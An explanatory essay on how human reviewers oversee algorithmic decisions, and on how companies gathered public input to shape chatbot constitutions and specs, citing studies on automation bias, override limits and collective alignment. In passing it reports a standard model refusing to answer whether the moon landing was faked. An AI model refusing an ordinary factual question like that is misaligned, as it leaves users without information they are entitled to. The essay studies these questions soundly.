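Explanations, the usual remedy for deference to a system, can make it worse. In *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) cite an experiment by Bansal and others in which explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. A triage doctor may ignore an explanation for lack of time or, with more time, find it too persuasive.

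People defer on moral questions too. *Robots in the moral loop* reviews laboratory studies in which people sometimes trusted moral recommendations from AI as much as human advice. In one, participants who worked with an industrial robot became more willing to break a moral rule for the greater good. Most of the studies used brief encounters and dilemmas with only two options, so the effect on someone who uses the same software every day could be weaker or stronger.

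An unfair recommendation is harder to catch than a wrong diagnosis, because no later test result exposes it. *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022) studied this problem with online workers who made hiring decisions with help from different models, measuring how biased the combined decisions were and how often they matched the model's own. The researchers suggest that models whose reasoning is hard to follow may reduce human bias by forcing people to reflect more. That would fit the finding about explanations, but deliberately giving reviewers obscure software would also make its errors harder to find. The researchers warn that the results may not carry over to real workplaces.

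Reviewers who defer to the system may still be blamed for its decisions. According to *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), when a person and an AI system share moral responsibility for a decision, people shift responsibility towards the person. The triage professionals felt less responsible when the software decided, so a reviewer could be held responsible for a decision that did not feel like theirs.

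### Whose values prevail when overrides are limited?

An organisation may worry about the opposite problem, a reviewer who disagrees too often. Tschiatschek and colleagues consider an employment office where officials choose an algorithm to serve certain goals, such as lowering unemployment fairly. The algorithm predicts each person's chance of finding work and recommends, for example, a training course. A caseworker makes the final decision. If caseworkers can overrule any recommendation, the officials have no control over which values the office serves, so the researchers looked at caseworkers who may change only a small share.

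They simulated this with a standard set of 506 housing records from Boston and no human participants. They trained a model to predict whether home values in an area were above the midpoint, and penalized it when its predictions were related to either of two sensitive features, the proportion of Black residents and the property tax rate. The penalty weights, 0.5 and 0.25, represented the officials' values.

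Tschiatschek and colleagues then found that a wide range of other weights would have led to the same decisions in all but 1% of cases. A reviewer who changed only about five of the 506 decisions could therefore produce the same results as a system with quite different values.

The reviewer may have more power than a limit of 1% suggests. But if very different weights lead to nearly the same decisions, choosing between them affects few people in this dataset. How much a limit restrains a reviewer depends on how many of the decisions are disputed. If a hospital triages 1,000 patients and 20 of the decisions are contests for a last bed, a doctor who may change 1% of all decisions can settle half of those contests.

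A well-meaning reviewer can also undermine the officials' goals. In a second simulation, the reviewer corrected randomly chosen predictions to match the true records. The more corrections the reviewer made, the further the results moved from the fairness goals, because the records were biased. A caseworker could do the same by refusing training to people with care duties on the grounds that such people rarely found jobs in the past. The caseworker might be right about the past, but the office may have introduced the training to change that pattern.

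Several reviewers can also miss a shared goal even when each acts fairly. Suppose an office wants to train equal shares of women and men. In one district, a caseworker sees 80 women and 20 men and gives training to 25% of each group. In another, a caseworker sees 20 women and 80 men and gives it to 50% of each. Across both districts, 30% of the women and 45% of the men get training. Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest showing reviewers running figures for the whole organisation. They tested this problem on the housing data, with mixed results. When reviewers pursued the officials' goals separately within two groups of areas, the decisions were more closely related to the property tax rate than under a single policy for everyone, but somewhat less closely related to the proportion of Black residents.

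Whether a reviewer's values should prevail depends on where the rule came from. If stakeholders voted on it, as in the food charity's design, a dispatcher who keeps picking the nearest pantry replaces the stakeholders' priorities with personal ones. If officials wrote the rule without asking anyone, a caseworker may be the only person in the process who has heard the applicant's side. In both cases, the researchers' advice to investigate frequent overrides seems right, since the overrides may reveal a fault in the rule or in the reviewer.

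### Supervisors and staffing software at Amazon

Some reviewers disagree with the software openly. HuffPost's *'Apágalo ahora y te lo explico'* (2026), based on internal documents obtained by Business Insider, reports that Amazon warehouse managers complained that staff-placement software recommended moving people away after a brief dip in the number of packages, even though the work could pick up again minutes later. One manager asked the engineers to turn it off. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* (2026) reports that managers also found loopholes to add staff hours.

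The managers had information that the software lacked and a reason to disagree, but the documents treat their overrides as a problem. According to one, Amazon can't meaningfully measure an algorithm's accuracy if people don't follow it. This is a fair point about testing, because nobody can see how a rejected recommendation would have turned out. HuffPost reported that the company planned to enforce the software's decisions much more strictly in 2026. Amazon replied that it was testing the technology at a few US sites and that managers still made the final staffing decisions.

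The managers' judgement isn't necessarily fairer than the software's. One manager asked whether the software understood that a large, strong man was better at chasing packages than a small woman of 67. A manager who knows the staff can spare someone a task that would injure them, but may also use that knowledge to make decisions based on age and sex.

*Caught in the Loop: How Algorithmic Management Disempowers Frontline Supervisors* (Özdemir, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2026) is about supervisors' loss of authority. A related paper, *A Taxonomy Of Algorithmic Co-Supervision* (Ozdemir, Alizadeh and Benlian, 2026), describes a shift from supervisors controlling workers alone to supervisors and algorithms controlling them jointly. A worker who asks a supervisor for an exception may then find that the supervisor can no longer grant it.

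### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As AlgoSoc's *Interactive workshop* (2025) explains, the purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists what the overseers should be able to do:

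- watch for anomalies
- stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output
- disregard, override or reverse it
- intervene in the system's operation

These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has moved their start to 2 December 2027 for uses that the act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

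The requirements cover several weaknesses that the triage study found, but telling reviewers about automation bias may not protect them from it. The participants in that study had instructions to be critical, and some still trusted the software more than themselves. The list of what overseers must have doesn't mention time, unless time counts as support. Fundamental rights give a reviewer grounds to reject discrimination but don't settle which of two patients with equal claims should get a bed.

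Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed government algorithms. An agency can answer criticism of a system by promising that a person will check its decisions, but the errors remain if that person can't catch them. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Humanwashing* that people use the phrase "human in the loop" to make AI systems look safe. The US health insurer Cigna may be an example. According to IMD's *The looming AI risk* (2026), once Cigna believed its algorithm could do the job, its only reason to keep people in the decision process was to comply with regulations.

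Oversight can fail even when reviewers are sincere, because a reviewer who shares a system's bias will see nothing to correct. At the AlgoSoc workshop, researchers, officials and members of civil society discussed two real decision systems, one in healthcare and one in welfare. They concluded that developers had built both on the biased intuitions of the professionals who were supposed to check them. These were impressions from a workshop, but Amsterdam's welfare model had a similar weakness because it learned from investigators' past decisions.

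Defenders of oversight rules can reply that a person does more than catch errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) identifies eight roles, including giving reasons for a decision, treating people with dignity and slowing a system down when that is useful. A welfare applicant may value an explanation from a caseworker even if the decision stays the same. That is a good reason to keep the caseworker, but it does not justify telling the applicant that the caseworker makes the system fair.

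### When does review change the outcome?

A participant interviewed for *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in the British public sector, described a social worker who had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. She read the summary and found that it completely misrepresented the assessment. If she had not read it, the client might have received the wrong care plan.

Her review worked because she took the time to read the summary, could compare it with the original assessment and had the authority to correct the result. The discrepancy also gave her a clear reason to disagree. A reviewer who sees only a risk score of 0.7 may have the same authority but nothing to compare the score with.

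To correct an error, a reviewer needs time, enough information, the confidence to override the software, and management's support, all in the same case. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer has time to read half the recommendations properly, and that half contains 50 of the errors. The information on the screen is enough to recognise 30 of these. The reviewer is confident enough to override 15, and management lets 12 of the overrides stand. Doubling the reviewer's time would raise the number of corrections to 24 and still leave 76 errors. If the reviewer also mistakenly changes 2% of the 900 sound recommendations, this adds 18 errors, more than the 12 corrected in the original case.

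Organisations can improve these odds by asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the recommendation, so that any disagreement becomes visible. They can also include a few recommendations they know to be unfair and count how many each reviewer rejects, since a reviewer who approves all of them isn't providing a safeguard.

Time is probably the hardest condition to meet, because organizations often buy the software to save it. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that this makes human review incoherent when general-purpose AI takes over a person's analysis, because an officer would have to redo much of the analysis to check it properly. Narrower tools avoid the problem when the officer only has to judge whether an output makes sense in a wider context. The triage doctor's situation is somewhere in between. Checking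 a survival estimate from scratch could take longer than the patient can wait, but the doctor can quickly see that the software has sent a sicker patient to the ward because she has no children.

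## How has the public shaped the rules that chatbots follow?

Unlike a triage recommendation, which a doctor can see before it takes effect, a chatbot's reply reaches the user unchecked, so its makers have to decide beforehand what values it should reflect. The food charity's method is hard to apply to chatbots because nobody can list all the requests in advance or describe them with the same features. A donation has eight features and a list of possible recipients, but a chatbot may get a question about the moon landing, a request for a campaign speech or a plea for help from someone in distress. Companies have therefore asked people for written principles as well as for choices between answers.

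A principle can cover cases nobody has thought of, but it leaves more to interpretation than a set of weights does. For example, two people who both want "balanced" answers may disagree about how much space to give a conspiracy theory.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses a training method called Constitutional AI, which gives a language model a written list of principles, or constitution. The model criticises and revises its own answers using these principles. It then compares pairs of answers, following instructions such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and is trained further to produce answers like those it chose. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a constitution more easily than the opaque choices of the paid raters that other training methods rely on.

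A small group of developers had chosen the principles for Claude. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the public to write an alternative set. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes the process. The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, because the survey company's tools did not allow it. They also screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data.

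Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) gives the invitation to participants as "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants had to vote on 30 before adding their own. They cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each, and submitted 1,127 statements.

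The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant entries, which left 275 statements. For example, they dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not report anything, although a participant could reasonably have wanted a chatbot that could.

Software then sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. The groups had 708 and 386 members, which adds up to more than the stated 1,002. Each statement received a score for **group-aware consensus**:

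consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

If 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement, it scores only 0.475, even though about 79% of all participants support it. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's standard constitution. This put the cut-off at about 0.72, so only the second statement would have become a rule.

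*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. The objection is partly right. Since neither share can exceed 100%, a statement needed support from at least 72% of each group. The smaller group could therefore block a principle it disliked, but it could not add one the larger group rejected. A minority spread across both groups, as people with a particular disability might be, could not block anything by itself.

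Finally, the researchers merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions to the model.

### How the public's chatbot differed

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two documents shared about half of their concepts. The public's constitution put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the chatbot should do than what it should avoid.

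| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The last two rows use Elo scores, where a gap of 22 points means that raters would prefer the higher-scoring model in about 53% of comparisons. The paper calls the last measure "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, but the difference between the models is small either way.

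The two models differed more clearly on a test of social bias, which uses questions that can't be answered from the given information to check whether a model relies on stereotypes. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability.

The public's model was also more likely to answer factual questions that some people dispute. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the scientific consensus, while the standard model refused to answer. But the public's model more often declined to give an opinion on political questions, so its answers matched Americans' survey responses slightly less well, by two to three percentage points for every political group from very conservative to very liberal.

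Training a chatbot on the public's principles made its answers less like the answers the public gives. This can happen because people with firm political views may still want a chatbot to stay out of politics. A company that trained its model to imitate opinion polls would miss that preference.

Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely such a model follows any specific principle. The participants also did not decide how to weigh principles that conflict, for instance when an impartial answer might help someone cause harm. The researchers left those trade-offs to the model.

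This may help explain why participants agreed so much. On the median statement, the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed was about 75 percentage points. Few people object to a respectful chatbot, but people may disagree about whether a particular answer is respectful.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked people about particular answers instead. Its Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), OpenAI mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people and said it wanted to consider much broader public input in future. *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports on a survey of about 1,000 people who could read English. They lived in 19 countries, with roughly a third in the United States.

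OpenAI selected requests to a chatbot for which people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 of these requests. Without reading the Spec, participants ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their choices. A language model then ranked the same answers by estimating what the Spec required.

On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is an imperfect measure of support for the Spec because OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on data about human preferences had probably influenced the ranking model. Its rankings may therefore have matched people's for reasons unrelated to the Spec.

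OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a language model looked for patterns, suggested new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes. The researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. However, a researcher couldn't read every response if a million people took part.

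The proposals then went through OpenAI's internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary, and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) give the same examples of what happened to them:

| Proposal | Decision |
|---|---|
| Make clear that models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic | Adopted |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular audiences | Not adopted, because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting |
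| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred until more research and safeguards are in place |

The adopted change clarified a rule that already allowed general political content. OwnYourAI notes that allowing erotica for adults also matched OpenAI's earlier intentions, but the company would have had to change its product as well as the wording of its rules. OpenAI did not adopt the proposal to allow tailored political content, the only one in the table that it opposed on principle.

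OpenAI had a serious reason for refusing it. A participant who reads one persuasive leaflet can't see the effect of a million leaflets, each written for a different voter. Here too, the value of a rule depends on everything else the system does, which people can't judge one answer at a time. But OpenAI selected the requests, interpreted the answers and decided which objections outweighed them. It did not ask the participants afterwards whether the final proposals reflected what they meant, or whether the risk of mass targeting would change their minds.

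### Does public input govern any current chatbot?

Both companies have used some of what people told them. Anthropic added a principle on respect for disability rights to Claude's constitution as a result of the public exercise, according to its 2024 model card for Claude 3. The model trained on the full public constitution was a research project, and Anthropic described its efforts as "very preliminary". OpenAI said it would include the adopted changes in the next version of its Spec, so they have probably had some influence on its later models. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is investing in collective alignment and similar ways of gathering public feedback.

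Each company owned its process, and in these accounts neither commits to following a public decision it disagrees with. On the scale used earlier for city projects, Anthropic's participants came closer to collaborating because they wrote the statements, while OpenAI consulted its participants about answers its models had written.

In January 2026, OpenAI researchers published more of the survey data. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned the responses into lists of criteria for judging a chatbot's answer to each request. They state that the criteria represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's. Other researchers can use the lists to measure how far a model departs from what the participants wanted, but OpenAI does not have to act on a poor score.

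### Learning principles from people's reasons

A ranking shows which answer someone prefers but not why. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two chatbots ask what this means, and a rater prefers the longer reply. Software given only the choice might infer that people like detail. But the rater wrote that the shorter reply seemed snarky and dismissive, which suggests a rule about tone.

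Bell and colleagues' method, Grounded Constitutional AI, starts from such explanations. A language model rewrites each one as a general principle. Software groups similar principles, the language model summarises each group, and the software keeps the summaries that best predict people's choices.

Raters' explanations alone would leave gaps, because they rarely mention dangers that a well-trained chatbot already avoids. The researchers therefore added principles from a survey in which people had described how AI should behave in general. These descriptions mentioned fairness and safety much more often. As few as three similar statements could form a group, which helped keep uncommon values. However, the last step favoured principles close to the centre of opinion and may have removed some of these values.

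In the researchers' survey, participants strongly preferred the new constitution to one that an older method had inferred from choices alone, both for themselves and for governing AI more widely. They also considered it more coherent, pluralistic and morally grounded. Models trained on the two constitutions performed about equally on standard benchmarks, but the one trained on the new constitution emphasized ethics, safety and non-discrimination more.

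The survey does not show that readers preferred the new constitution because of its explanations. The new constitution also included the general principles, and readers might have preferred it simply because it mentioned fairness and safety. Testing a version with the explanations but without the general principles would help to separate the two effects.

### What happens to disagreement?

Summarising many people's reasons tends to hide their conflicts, as the two forms of the criteria released by Hitzig and colleagues show. The full form keeps all the usable criteria, about 15 per request, while the short form keeps up to four that are popular and compatible with one another.

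One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full list includes one criterion that the chatbot should leave out moral and religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another that it should include relevant Islamic context. The short list contains neither, so a developer who used only that list would not know that people had disagreed about religion. The researchers acknowledge that short lists often reflect the dominant views among participants.

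The full form needs a rule for weighing conflicting criteria. Each criterion that an answer satisfies adds to the answer's score its average rating, from −10 to 10, multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate at 6 adds 12 points (6 × 2), while one that a single person writes and rates at 10 adds 10 points. This gives unusual views a good deal of influence, but it also rewards people for giving their own suggestions the highest rating.

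Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on new answers with 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. When two answers had different scores, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the group's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs, so they predict the group's preferences better than any one member's.

Online communities face the same problem on a smaller scale when they moderate comments. **Jury learning** is a machine learning method that makes explicit whose judgement counts. The software learns from many people's past decisions and predicts how each of them would judge a new comment. The moderators decide what kinds of people should sit on the jury, and the jurors' predicted votes determine the outcome.

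Suppose someone posts a joke about disability on a forum for wheelchair users. The software predicts that four members of a 12-person jury drawn from the general public would call it abusive, so the joke stays up. The moderators then reserve six of the seats for wheelchair users, and the software predicts that five of them would call it abusive. If two of the other six jurors agree, the vote is seven to five and the joke is removed.

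An ordinary classifier trained on everyone's pooled decisions would probably have followed the general public without showing the moderators that wheelchair users saw the joke differently. With a jury, the moderators can see the disagreement and debate who should get the seats, much as the food charity's participants discussed each group's voting weight. They still have to agree on who gets the seats, and the software predicts the jurors' decisions without consulting real jurors. Its predictions for wheelchair users may be poor if it has seen few of their decisions.

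### Could a language model stand in for the people consulted?

All these projects already rely on language models to interpret what people said. A company could go further and use a model to predict how the public would answer, which would be far cheaper than a survey.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* suggests that much of the public's disagreement would disappear if language models answered surveys in people's place. The researchers gave several models the same 14 choices between kidney patients that McElfresh and colleagues had given to people, and repeated the exercise 60 times with each model. People chose the less popular patient in 17.3% of answers, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for the models.

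The researchers repeated the same prompts instead of asking the models to imagine 60 different people, which might have produced more varied answers. But they cite work by Schröder and colleagues, who found that small changes in wording substantially altered models' answers, even when the models were trained to mimic human judgement. A company that simulated its public this way could get different results by rephrasing the question.

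The models also sometimes disagreed with the majority. Most people favoured the patient with more dependents when nothing else differed, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer. GPT-4o agreed with the majority in that case, but not when the patients' ages and drinking habits also differed. Newer models may do better.

The models rarely chose a coin flip when the researchers offered one, although people often do. Fine-tuning on a small number of human decisions made the models choose more like people and express indecision more often. Someone has to consult people first to collect those decisions, so the resulting model might extend a consultation to new cases but could not replace it.

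A panel of models might also favour proposals that another model wrote. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added two options to each of 307 moral dilemmas, a compromise and an option that changed the terms of the conflict. People wrote the added options for about half of the dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote the rest. The table shows how often participants and 15 language models chose one of the added options.

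| Who chose | Options written by people | Options written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Language models (average) | 41.0% | 82.0% |

The two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, so the comparison doesn't prove that authorship caused the gap. But people chose the extra options about equally often in both sets, so GPT-5's options probably weren't much better. If models do tend to choose machine-written text, OpenAI's automated method could have a similar bias, because one language model proposes changes to the Spec and another helps select them.

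Models seem better suited to drafting options than to choosing among them. Evaluators in Choi and colleagues' study generally preferred the models' alternatives to those written by people, although there was some trade-off between how well constructed an option was and how practical it was. A company could have a model draft several versions of a disputed rule, explain the likely consequences of each, and send them back to the people it had surveyed. The participants who wanted tailored political content could then say whether they still wanted it after reading about mass targeting.
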